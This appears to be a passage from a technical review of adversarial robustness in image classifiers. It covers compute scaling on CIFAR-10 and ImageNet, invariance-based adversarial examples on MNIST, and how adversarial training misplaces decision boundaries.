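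An earlier forecast has already failed. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks with different sizes, losses and numbers of attack steps, some with a million synthetic images. They fitted the best accuracy at each level of computation with

$$\text{accuracy}=C\times(\text{FLOPs})^{0.01}$$

where C is a constant. With this exponent, ten times as much computation raises an accuracy of 60% to only 61.4%. Their best network reached 60.14% under AutoAttack. By their formula, getting from there to 73.71% would take at least several hundred thousand times as much computation, even allowing for rounding in the exponent. The record run used roughly 35 times as much as their largest training setup.

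Data is the most likely reason for the difference. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 times as many synthetic images, from better generators. Debenedetti and colleagues had found that accuracy improved faster with computation when they added synthetic images, and recommended more work on extra data. Their training code may also have been weaker. When they copied a published setup with a reported accuracy of 63.58%, they got only 59.92% and could not find the cause.

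Both forecasts are for scaling up a particular training method, so they cannot predict the effect of a better method or better data.

### The CIFAR-10 record since 2024

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) set the next record without extra training. It added a filter before each activation function in Bartoldson and colleagues' trained network. Each filter replaces values close to their channel's average with that average. Small variations around the average carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them. AutoAttack accuracy rose from 73.71% to 75.28%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.05 points. Achieving the same gain through scaling alone would take about four times as much computation, according to Bartoldson and colleagues' formula.

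Part of the gain may be gradient masking. The filter is flat around the average, so its gradient there is zero, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge. They tested for masking on a small network:

| Attack on a small CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 50-step PGD | 51.56% | 53.89% |
| PGD adapted to avoid the filters | 51.56% | 53.56% |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 57.37% | 60.30% |

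Most of the improvement survived the adapted attack, which is evidence of real protection. But the researchers designed that attack themselves and reported it only for this small network, so the 75.28% record is less certain than the 73.71% it replaced.

There is no sign of a higher score since then. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked Bartoldson and colleagues' network first among the models it tested. The MeanSparse network tops Bunzel's catalogue, but the catalogue ends in 2024, so researchers may have kept making progress but stopped submitting to the leaderboard.

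### Adversarial training on a billion images

The strongest case for scale comes from ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained vision transformers with up to a billion weights on as many as 1.3 billion web images, using a method they called AdvXL.

Web images have captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL uses part of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to convert each caption into a list of numbers. The image network learns to produce a matching list for the attacked image. To classify a photograph, it compares its output with the lists for the class names.

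To keep the computation manageable, most of the training used very small images and an attack of only one or two steps. A much shorter second stage used full-size images and three-step attacks. In a test with a smaller network, halving the images' width and height cut total computation by 75% and robust accuracy by 2.0 points. The second stage raised robust accuracy from 39.3% to 52.5%.

The table shows what larger networks and datasets added, under a 20-step PGD attack with an L∞ radius of 4/255.

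| Network | Largest training set | Relative computation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.3 million images | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Large | 1.3 million | 3 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| Huge | 1.3 million | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| Large | 13 million | 3 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| Huge | 13 million, longer training | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| Huge | 1.3 billion, longer training | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

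When trained only on the standard ImageNet photographs, the huge network used more than three times as much computation as the large one and gained only 0.2 points of robust accuracy. Giving the large network more varied images added 1.4 points with no extra computation. The biggest gains came from combining a larger network, a larger dataset and longer training. Wang and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau, and clean accuracy rose along with robustness.

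Their largest network reached 71.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier network in their comparison, and took about 12 times as much computation. They estimate that it would have taken about 250 times as much without the small images and weak early attacks.

### Gains under norms not used in training

AdvXL trains only against L∞ attacks, but it also improved robustness to L2 and L1 attacks. The first two rows of the table show the same convolutional network from Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, tested on images of two sizes.

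| Network | L∞, 4/255 | L2, 2 | L1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, 224-pixel images | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| Same network, 320-pixel images | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| Largest AdvXL network | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

Scale made the AdvXL network more robust in general but did not remove its particular weakness to L1 attacks. The network was almost as robust under L2 as under L∞. Its L1 accuracy was 12.9 points above the earlier network's best, but its L∞ accuracy improved by nearly as much, so the gap between them narrowed only slightly, from 25.6 points for the earlier network on larger images to 24.3 for AdvXL.

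Testing the convolutional network on 320-pixel images instead of 224-pixel ones added 11.6 points under L1 but only 1.7 under L∞. This is probably because the larger images have about twice as many pixels, so the same total change affects a smaller share of each image. The second row is the fairer comparison because the last stage of AdvXL's training used 336-pixel images.

Better design can also improve robustness without more computing power. Singh and colleagues found that small changes to the training schedule and to a network's first layers improved L∞ robustness, and improved robustness under other norms even more.

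Scale has a weaker effect on attacks that are not limited by a norm. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against attacks such as geometric patterns laid over the picture. The attacks' success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points with each tenfold increase in weights. Models with more weights also tended to have more data, so these simple trends do not separate the two effects. The most robust model was trained on a carefully selected dataset less than a hundredth the size of some of the others. None of the models had gone through adversarial training, and the attacks did not use gradients, so the results are weak evidence about AdvXL's method.

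### Whether the CIFAR-10 plateau applies elsewhere

The ImageNet results do not contradict the CIFAR-10 forecast. A robust accuracy of 71.0% is far below 90%, and steady gains at that level are compatible with a plateau at a higher accuracy. Wang and colleagues also trained too few networks to fit a reliable formula, and they changed several things at once.

But there is little reason to expect the same plateau on ImageNet. The plateau depends on the images, the perturbation radius, the labels and the training method, which all differ between the two datasets. A CIFAR-10 image is only 32 pixels wide, so it has little detail to help a person or a network recognise an altered object. ImageNet photographs are much more detailed, and the usual radius is half as large. Both differences should make invalid images rarer, although Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that small L2 changes can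 also fool people on ImageNet photographs. They counted how many CIFAR-10 images become invalid under attack, but nobody has yet done this for the ImageNet benchmark.

Their formula is a good guide to the next tenfold or hundredfold increase in computation for WideResNets on CIFAR-10. The plateau near 90% is plausible for that benchmark, to within several points. The figure of 10³⁰ FLOPs is much less certain, because near a plateau a small error in E greatly changes the required computation. If E were 0.49 instead of 0.48, reaching the accuracy that the formula predicts for 10³⁰ FLOPs would take about 10³⁵.

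## MNIST digits that change class within the permitted perturbation

The invalid CIFAR-10 images, which no longer fit their labels after an attack, suggest a problem with training as well as testing. If the perturbation ball around a 3 contains an image that people read as an 8, successful adversarial training makes the network classify that image as a 3. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that this happens on MNIST, in networks that had scored well on the usual robustness tests.

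### Too sensitive or too constant

Let f(x) be the classifier's prediction for an image x, and O(x) the class that people would choose, or ⊥ if they find that the image fits no class. An attacker who starts from an image the classifier gets right can cause two opposite errors.

In a sensitivity-based adversarial example, the familiar kind, the prediction changes although the image still shows the same thing. In an invariance-based adversarial example x*, the image changes class but the prediction stays the same:

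$$f(x^*)=f(x),\qquad O(x^*)\ne O(x),\qquad O(x^*)\ne\bot,\qquad \|x^*-x\|\le\varepsilon$$

Standard robustness tests look only for changed predictions, so they count an invariance-based example as a success for the defence.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues introduced the term in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) and set no limit on the size of the change. They built an ImageNet network that can run backwards. Its final layer has one value per class, which together determine the prediction, and many other values that the classifier ignores. They combined the class values from one photograph with the ignored values from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but received exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as the first.

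These networks had only ordinary training, so adversarial training is not the only cause of the problem. Jacobsen and colleagues blamed the cross-entropy loss, which trains a network to find enough evidence to predict the label but not to use the rest. Tramèr and colleagues added the size limit because, without one, any 3 that a network already misclassifies as an 8 would count as an attack on every 8.

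### The smallest change that alters the class

For an image x with label y, the size of the smallest class-changing perturbation is

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\Delta\| : O(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

Tramèr and colleagues edited an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch, replacing the bird with a pineapple. The change had an L2 norm of 19, so ε* for this photograph is at most 19. Random noise with the same norm is imperceptible and leaves the class unchanged, so the L2 norm alone does not show whether a change alters the class.

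This leaves the developer without a good choice of radius. With a radius below ε*, training does not cover larger harmless changes, and the network may still be too sensitive to them. With a radius above ε*, the ball contains an image of another class, and training teaches the network the wrong label for it. A network that fully meets its training objective at the large radius must get that image wrong, whereas one trained at a small radius might still classify images with larger harmless changes correctly.

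### Why a better distance is hard to build

A developer could try to replace the norm with a distance that matches human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if, for every image, all images of the same class are closer to it than any image of another class. Their Lemma 4 shows that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

The proof works in both directions. Given an aligned distance, a classifier can store one labelled example of each digit and give any new image the label of the nearest one. It is always right, because the stored example of the correct class must be closer than the other nine. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides an aligned distance, which is 0 between two images of the same class and 1 between images of different classes.

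The lemma rules out an easy way to obtain a perfect distance, but adversarial training only requires a ball that contains no other class, and any norm provides one if the radius is small enough. An imperfect learned distance could still allow more harmless changes than a pixel norm does.

### Making the digits and asking people to label them

To turn a 3 into an 8 at an L∞ radius of 0.4, an attacker can fade the white strokes from a brightness of 1 to 0.6 and draw the missing strokes at 0.4. All the strokes are then similar shades of grey, so a person may see a complete 8. At a radius of 0.3, the original strokes have a brightness of at least 0.7 and the new ones at most 0.3, so the 3 stands out more.

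Tramèr and colleagues automated this for 100 random test digits. For each digit, a program searched the training set for a similar-looking digit of another class. It could rotate the candidates by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to six pixels, and stretch or resize them. It then brought the value of each pixel in the test digit as close to the match as the radius allowed.

Another version limited the L0 norm, which is the number of pixels changed. It divided the difference between the two digits into patches and kept only those that seemed necessary to change the class, which halved the number of altered pixels. Successful examples changed an average of about 26 of the 784 pixels. One of the researchers altered another 50 random test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

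Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw a digit gave it the same new class.

| Change to the digit | Automated | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, radius 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞, radius 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| L0, about 26 pixels | 55% | not given |

The results obtained by hand show that the program missed many possible changes at a radius of 0.4, so its success rates understate how often the ball around a digit contains an image of another class.

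Some of the automated rates may not follow the 70% rule. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same five researchers, gives the same 21% and 55% but reports that only 14 and 48 of the 100 digits met the threshold. The higher figures probably include digits for which the most common answer changed but fewer than 70% of people agreed.

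### A certificate for the wrong label

The clearest failure came from a network by Huan Zhang and colleagues (not the team behind TRADES). For 87% of the test digits, the network was mathematically guaranteed to keep predicting the original, correct label under any L∞ change of up to 0.4.

On the 100 automated digits at this radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63% (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the 50 handmade digits, it agreed with people on 12%, about as often as random guessing would.

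We would expect these scores from a network that never changes its answer, because people still saw the original digit in 63% of the automated images, and 88% of the handmade ones had changed class. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the prediction stays constant, which is an error once the digit has become a different one. The 50 handmade digits started as random test images, so they also suggest that the network's true robust accuracy at this radius is close to 12%, give or take about nine points for the small sample.

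### How agreement changes with the training radius

Tramèr and colleagues also compared several networks with people on the automatically generated digits that had changed class. The second column of the table gives the usual robust accuracy, measured against the original labels.

| Network | Robust accuracy, L∞ 0.3 | Agreement with people, L∞ 0.3 | Agreement, L∞ 0.4 | Agreement, L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
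| Ordinary training | 0% | 33% | 51% | 80% |
| PGD against L∞, radius 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| Binary-ABS, which rounds pixels to black or white | 77% | 0% | 8% | 47% |

The two robust networks' labels matched people's labels less often in every column. Rounding explains this because it turns a new stroke with a brightness of 0.4 black, which erases it, and turns an old stroke at 0.6 white again, so the network receives the original digit. The threshold filters that Tramèr and Boneh found in Mądry's network have a similar effect on strokes no brighter than 0.3.

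The comparison with ordinary training is not very reliable. Only 21 digits changed class at a radius of 0.3, so the ordinary network's 33% represents seven digits. That network also had a different architecture from the PGD-trained one. In Jacobsen and colleagues' 2019 paper, another undefended network, used as the baseline, agreed with people on 0% of the L∞ digits and 54% of the L0 digits, no better than the PGD-trained network.

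Another experiment avoids this problem by training the same architecture at several L∞ radii. The robust accuracies below are measured against the original labels.

| Training radius | PGD attack, radius 0.3 | PGD attack, radius 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 90% |

Although a larger training radius is better by this measure, agreement with people on the class-changed digits fell as the radius grew. For networks trained against L1 attacks, raising the radius from 5 to 15 also increased robust accuracy against changes to 25 pixels, from 41% to 65%, while agreement with people on the L0 digits fell.

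Adversarially trained networks also kept their predictions constant outside the training ball, even when a digit's class had changed. A network trained at a radius of 0.2 gained almost no protection against PGD at 0.3, yet it matched human labels less often than an undefended network on digits altered by 0.3 or more. Tramèr and colleagues saw some of this effect even at training radii below 0.1, where wrong labels inside the ball are unlikely to be the cause. The network seems to apply the constant prediction to images not covered in training, so choosing a radius below ε* may not remove the problem entirely.

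### Why the errors do not show up in ordinary tests

These networks classified 99% of unaltered digits correctly, despite assigning wrong labels to so many altered images. MNIST digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white, so neither the training set nor the test set contains the ambiguous grey digits.

Tramèr and colleagues explain this with artificial data. The true class z is +1 or −1, and two of the features are

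$$x_1=\frac z2,\qquad x_2=\begin{cases}+z & \text{with probability } \frac{1+1/k}{2}\\ -z & \text{with probability } \frac{1-1/k}{2}\end{cases}$$

People judge the class from the sign of x₁ alone. Among all possible inputs, k is large. If it is 100, x₂ matches the class only 50.5% of the time and is nearly useless. But people tend to leave unusual inputs out of datasets, which lowers k. If k is 1.02 in the dataset, x₂ matches the class 99% of the time.

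A classifier that uses only x₂ has 99% robust accuracy at an L∞ radius of 0.99, since no permitted change can make +1 negative. But a change slightly larger than 0.5 reverses both x₁ and the true class, so an attacker can always find a permitted change that makes the classifier disagree with people.

They call x₂ an overly robust feature. A possible example in MNIST is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, which is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this dataset but not in handwriting generally.

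### Data augmentation and new labels

If the dataset is too uniform, making it more varied should help. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the training digits slightly before each L∞ attack, so that the network could rely less on cues that such movements disturb. High robust accuracy at large radii became harder to reach, as expected if some attacked digits no longer fit their labels. Agreement with people improved, but networks trained at large radii still agreed with them less often than an undefended network did.

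Rauter, Nocker and colleagues tried correcting the labels instead in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023). Ten people labelled 500 digits made with the automated method, and the researchers added these digits to every round of PGD training. They tested the trained model's agreement with people on 100 handmade digits from the 2020 study.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, radius 0.3 | Agreement with people |
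|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| PGD | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| PGD with relabelled digits | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The models in the first two rows have the same architecture, which strengthens the case that adversarial training itself reduces agreement. The relabelled digits restored more than half of the lost agreement but lowered accuracy under PGD by ten points. Both tests used only 100 images, and the results fluctuated during training, so the exact size of this trade-off is uncertain.

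The correct labels had to come from people. When Rauter and colleagues trained an ordinary network further on the algorithm's labels, its accuracy on unperturbed images fell to 7.9%.

### What later work found on photographs

MNIST is unusually well suited to this attack because its digits are simple lines, and a few extra strokes can turn one into another. The L∞ radius of 0.3 is also almost ten times the 8/255 normally used for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust at large radii, and they expected the same trade-off elsewhere once training improved. They cite earlier studies in which perturbations of 25/255 and 32/255 changed the class people saw in CIFAR-10 images.

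In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used adversarially trained networks to find changes to ImageNet photographs that affect how people categorise them. They showed altered animal photographs to online volunteers for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine categories. With an L2 limit of 30, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original category. When they aimed for a particular new category, people chose it about 60% of the time. Viewing times of up to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

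For many photographs, then, ε* is probably below 30, which is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet images. But 30 is ten times the radius used to train the network that produced these changes. That network was also still too sensitive rather than too constant, since people needed a change about twice as large as a similar network did before their answers shifted to the same degree.

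Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of L2 norm up to 16, compared with the standard radius of 0.5. The images ended up looking like coloured noise, but the network kept the original label with almost complete confidence. Adversarial training gave no protection. Because the altered images have no new class, they are not invariance-based examples as defined above.

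Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated how much images can vary while a network still assigns them to the same class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural images of one class vary in about 20. Across 18 networks, the range was narrower for the more robust ones, though still far wider than it would be for people. Adversarial training may therefore reduce confident errors far from real images, even if it increases errors close to them. Part of the difference between networks could come from the fixed confidence threshold, since robust networks are usually only 60–70% confident even on test images they classify correctly.

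The evidence at the standard CIFAR-10 radius, 8/255, is mixed. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) judged from examples that changes of 8/255 leave the class intact, some changes of 16/255 partly alter it, and changes of 32/255 often replace it. Low-contrast images changed class at smaller radii than high-contrast ones, so a single radius does not suit all images equally well. The labelling study by Bartoldson and colleagues is stronger evidence that 8/255 is too large for some images. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) adds two images that a lecture audience, choosing from only a few classes, misread in the same way as the network. In both Bartoldson's and Fort's studies, the network's prediction had changed too, so neither shows a network wrongly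 keeping its old label.

Addepalli and colleagues also found that raising the radius of PGD training from 8/255 to 16/255, where labels start to become wrong, cut clean accuracy from 81.1% to 64.9%. They attribute the drop to conflicting labels. For example, the attack can make a frog look partly like a deer, but training still labels the image "frog".

The remedy relaxes the label for large perturbations. In half of the training steps with large perturbations, the target is a blend of the network's predictions for the clean image and for a more heavily attacked version, which allows the network to partly change its answer. In the other half, the target is the prediction for the clean image, and the attack must keep the image close to the original, as measured by a learned perceptual distance. Training this way at 16/255 gave 80.2% clean accuracy. Without either change, accuracy was still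 77.2%, so conflicting labels probably explain only a small part of the 16-point drop. Much of the rest could come from other differences in the training method, such as increasing the radius gradually.

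## How training on fixed labels moves decision boundaries on CIFAR-10

Adversarial training can misplace decision boundaries even when every image in the perturbation ball keeps its class, which was not the case in the MNIST examples. The training objective applies the original label with full confidence up to the edge of the ball and never penalises overly large margins. Several research groups attribute the problem to the labels, but changing them has removed only part of the damage.

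### Full confidence at the edge of the ball

Supervised training usually gives the correct class a target probability of 1 and every other class 0, which researchers call a one-hot label. The cross-entropy loss on an attacked image is then

$$L=-\log p_y(x+\delta)$$

where p_y is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The loss reaches zero only when that probability is 1. At a boundary between two classes, the probability is at most 0.5 and the loss is at least 0.69. Adversarial training uses the loss at the worst point in the ball, so the network has to be almost certain of the label even there.

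Suppose an input is a single number x, the decision boundary is at 0, and a classifier with weight w gives the positive class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). An example at x = 1 gets a probability of 95% if w is about 2.9. If an attacker can move the example to 0.1, keeping the probability at 95% requires w to be about 29. The probability then rises from 5% at x = −0.1 to 95% at x = 0.1. A network that cannot learn such a steep change can still lower its loss on this example by moving the boundary away from it, towards examples of the other class.

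Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020) argue in *CAT* that a good classifier should give two classes equal probability at the boundary between them, whatever the label of the original image. To show how adversarial training can misplace the boundary, they use artificial two-class data that a straight line can separate with a margin of 1.75 on each side. Adversarial training with a radius of 1 finds nearly the right line. With a radius of 4, the line is much worse, because no line that separates the classes can be 4 away from every point, so training fits some points at the expense of others.

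In this illustration, a ball of radius 4 around a point 1.75 from the true boundary extends well into the other class, so some of the labels in the ball are wrong, as on MNIST. The illustration is therefore not evidence that one-hot labels do harm when the class stays the same.

Cheng and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at three L∞ radii and tested each version at a radius of 0.01, or about 2.6/255.

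| Training radius | Robust accuracy on training images | Robust accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.96% | 69.79% |
| 0.02 | 99.99% | 69.06% |
| 0.03 | 99.16% | 66.04% |

On CIFAR-10, the network fitted almost all the training images at every radius, including difficult ones, and a larger radius mainly hurt performance on new images. The artificial example therefore does not explain this result, which looks more like overfitting.

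Late in adversarial training, robust accuracy often falls on test images while it keeps rising on training images. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* links this overfitting to the labels. Its explanation is that some images naturally lie close to a boundary, so a one-hot label is unsuitable for their attacked versions, and the network can fit it only by memorising it. A penalty on overconfident predictions removed much of the overfitting across several datasets, architectures and types of attack. This is good evidence that full confidence does some harm, although the penalty could also help by making memorisation harder in general.

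### A separate radius and a softer label for each image

Cheng and colleagues' remedy, customized adversarial training, gives each training image its own perturbation radius, which starts at zero and can grow to at most 8/255. Each time the image comes up, the program attacks it with a radius 0.005 larger than the current one. The image keeps the larger radius only if the attack fails. Adjusting the radius takes almost no extra computation, because the program also uses the attacked image to update the weights.

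The label becomes less certain as the radius grows:

$$\tilde y_i=(1-c\,\varepsilon_i)\,y_i+c\,\varepsilon_i\,u$$

Here y is the one-hot label, u is a random set of class probabilities that add up to 1, and c is 10 in the experiments. At the maximum radius, the target is about 69% original label and 31% random probabilities. At a radius of 0.01, it is 90% original label.

The formula does not quite match the argument for it. An image with a margin of only 0.01 reaches the boundary after a perturbation of that size. The two nearest classes should have equal probability there, but the image's target still favours the original class by at least nine to one. An image with a very large margin gets the most uncertain label, even though it is still far from any boundary after a perturbation of 8/255. The method also spreads the uncertainty at random instead of assigning it to the neighbouring class.

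Cheng and colleagues reported results far above any others at the time. A large convolutional network reached 93.5% clean accuracy and 73.4% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 87.3% and 52.7% for standard PGD training. The robust accuracy is almost certainly too high. It fell to 61.9% under an attack with a different loss, and they did not test the network with AutoAttack. Four years later, Bartoldson and colleagues set a record with a much larger model that reached only 73.7% under AutoAttack.

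Cheng and colleagues checked for gradient masking, but their checks were weak. They extended PGD to 500 steps on a smaller network, which lowered accuracy by about two points, but extra steps help little against masked gradients. They also tested the customized network on adversarial examples made for ordinary networks, and it classified 88.7% of them correctly. Those examples are easy for any robust network, and the standard PGD-trained network classified 85.8% of them correctly.

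### Margins larger than the attack requires

A network also loses accuracy if it moves a boundary further than the attack requires. To measure this, researchers pick a direction v and find the distance from an image to the boundary along it. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, write this margin as

$$m(x,v)=\min\{|a| : x+a\,v \text{ lies on the decision boundary}\}$$

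where v has length 1. An adversarial direction is the direction of the change that PGD finds for an image. If the permitted change in that direction has length r, a margin slightly above r is enough to resist it.

*Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off* (Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2022) found that adversarial training increases the margin along certain adversarial directions by more than robustness requires, and argues that this is why clean accuracy falls. For example, when the boundary moves too far from a cat image, the region labelled "cat" can grow to include ordinary photographs of dogs.

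Their remedy, helper-based adversarial training, adds examples just outside the ball with deliberately different labels. It works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on the same data.
2. During adversarial training, find the usual harmful change r for each image x.
3. Double the change to make a helper image, x + 2r.
4. Label the helper with the class that the ordinary network predicts for x + r.

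The full loss is

$$L(f(x),y)+\beta\,L(f(x),f(x+r))+\gamma\,L(f(x+2r),\hat y)$$

where ŷ is the helper's label, and β and γ set the balance between the terms. The first two terms are the same as in TRADES. At a radius of 8/255, the middle term pushes the boundary beyond 8/255. If the ordinary network was fooled, the last term pulls the boundary back to within 16/255 in the same direction.

The helper label is usually wrong, because a person would usually give the helper image its original label. The method is designed to give up robustness outside the chosen radius to recover clean accuracy. Whether a margin is excessive therefore depends on the attacks that the developer expects. For example, a margin of 14/255 is excessive if the developer expects attacks of 8/255, but is needed if they expect attacks of 12/255.

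Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli used their code, *Helper-based Adversarial Training*, to train a small CIFAR-10 network to 84.9% clean accuracy and 49.1% robust accuracy at 8/255. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, PGD training with weight averaging gave a small network 82.4% and 50.5%. The helpers may have added two or three points of clean accuracy with little loss of robustness, which would fit Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's own conclusion. But the comparison is only approximate because the two networks had different training schedules.

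Liang and colleagues tried to prevent the excess by varying the attack radius from image to image. They measured the margins of training images on a network already trained at 8/255 and sorted the correctly classified images into three groups. The 40% closest to a boundary get the largest margin in their group as their radius, the next 30% get their group's average margin, and the remaining 30% get the smallest margin in theirs. Images that the network misclassifies get no attack. The new network also learns to match the scores that a teacher network, trained at 6/255, gives to clean images. Liang and colleagues report higher clean accuracy with competitive robustness on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

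In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) calculated how fast the decision boundary moves relative to each training image. They found that adversarial training moved it away from some vulnerable images and closer to others at the same time. The average margin can therefore rise while some images become easier to attack.

### Directions that the network learns to ignore

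Adversarial training also increases margins in directions that the training attacks hardly use. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) measured margins separately for low-frequency changes, which vary gradually across an image, and high-frequency changes, which affect fine detail. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had fairly similar margins at all frequencies, a sign that it used both kinds of information. After adversarial training with an L2 limit, the margins had grown most at high frequencies, even though the training attacks had consisted almost entirely of low-frequency changes.

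Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used artificial data to help explain how this can happen. Each point had 100 values, and two features identified its class. The first feature was +ε for one class and −ε for the other. The second placed the classes in alternating bands, 10 units apart. When ε was below 0.2, the network used the bands and almost ignored the first feature. When ε was above 0.5, it used only the first feature and separated the classes with a nearly straight boundary. Moving the training points by a few tenths of a unit was enough to change which feature the network used.

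A few images can have a similar effect on a real network. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 90% test accuracy and replaced 100 random training images with adversarial versions that kept the original labels. After brief further training, the boundary had moved much further from those 100 images in the directions of the original attacks. It had changed far less around 1,000 images they had left unchanged, and test accuracy was still 90%.

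Ignoring fine detail can only partly explain the loss of clean accuracy. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed, its accuracy on the original images was only about three percentage points lower than usual. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network lost about eight points. The networks differed, so the comparison is rough, but adversarial training probably also suppresses useful information at lower frequencies.

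### Flatter boundaries and attackers who see only decisions

Adversarial training tends to make decision boundaries flatter as well as more distant. Flatter boundaries can help an attacker who sees only the predicted class. The attacker finds a point on the boundary, tests nearby points to estimate which way the boundary faces, and uses this estimate to find a smaller change that still fools the network. The estimate is more accurate if the boundary is flat.

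Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, compared an ordinary ImageNet network with an adversarially trained one. They defined robustness gain as

$$\eta=\frac{\text{L2 size of the change needed to fool the robust network}}{\text{L2 size of the change needed to fool the ordinary network}}$$

DeepFool, an attack that uses gradients to look for the smallest successful change, needed changes of size 3.618 for the robust network and 0.209 for the ordinary one, a difference of about 17 times. It also took fewer steps against the robust network (a median of two, compared with four) because that network behaved more like a linear classifier.

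The robust network required larger changes than the ordinary one in every case, but the gain was lower for attackers who saw only decisions, and lowest for those who could test the fewest images. This pattern alone does not show that the flat boundary helps these attackers. An attacker with little information also needs large changes to fool the ordinary network, which lowers the ratio between the two networks even if the robust one is no easier to fool.

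Rahmati and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing two attacks. GeoDA, which assumes a flat boundary, and HopSkipJump, which is more general, needed changes of almost the same size against the ordinary network. Against the robust network, GeoDA needed much smaller changes than HopSkipJump for the same number of queries. Exploiting the flatness therefore helps an attacker, but it cancels only part of the protection from larger margins.

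### Images that remain easy to attack

Images close to a decision boundary are the hardest to protect, and researchers disagree about how to train on them. *Robust Alignment* (2026) describes two opposing approaches in its review of earlier work. Some methods give these images more weight because the images have the most influence on where the boundary lies. Others give them less weight or use smaller perturbations, because a full-strength attack on them makes the task too difficult.

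Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, argue that adversarial training already focuses too much on the images that remain vulnerable. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with PGD and measured how much an attack changed its raw class scores. The scores changed less on images where the attack succeeded than where it failed. In an ordinary network tested with random noise, the scores changed more on the images that the noise caused it to misclassify.

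Wang and Liu conclude that the network has learned to treat perturbations of vulnerable images as noise, when it should use them to place the boundary correctly. But an image that starts close to the boundary needs only a small change in its scores to cross it. We would therefore expect the same measurements if the vulnerable images were simply harder to classify, so the measurements do not establish that the network learned those images too well.

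Their remedy adds a condition on the network's internal response h. If x′ is the attacked version of x, and α is between 0 and 1, then

$$\|h(x+\alpha(x'-x))-h(x)\|=\alpha\,\|h(x')-h(x)\|$$

Halfway to the attacked image, for example, the network's response should have changed half as much as it does at the full attack. This should let the network approach a boundary gradually while keeping the same final answer. However, a network whose response never changed would also satisfy the equation, because both sides would be zero, so the condition does not on its own prevent the network from ignoring changes to the image. Wang and Liu report that the condition improved the balance between clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets, compared with four standard methods and 12 newer ones.

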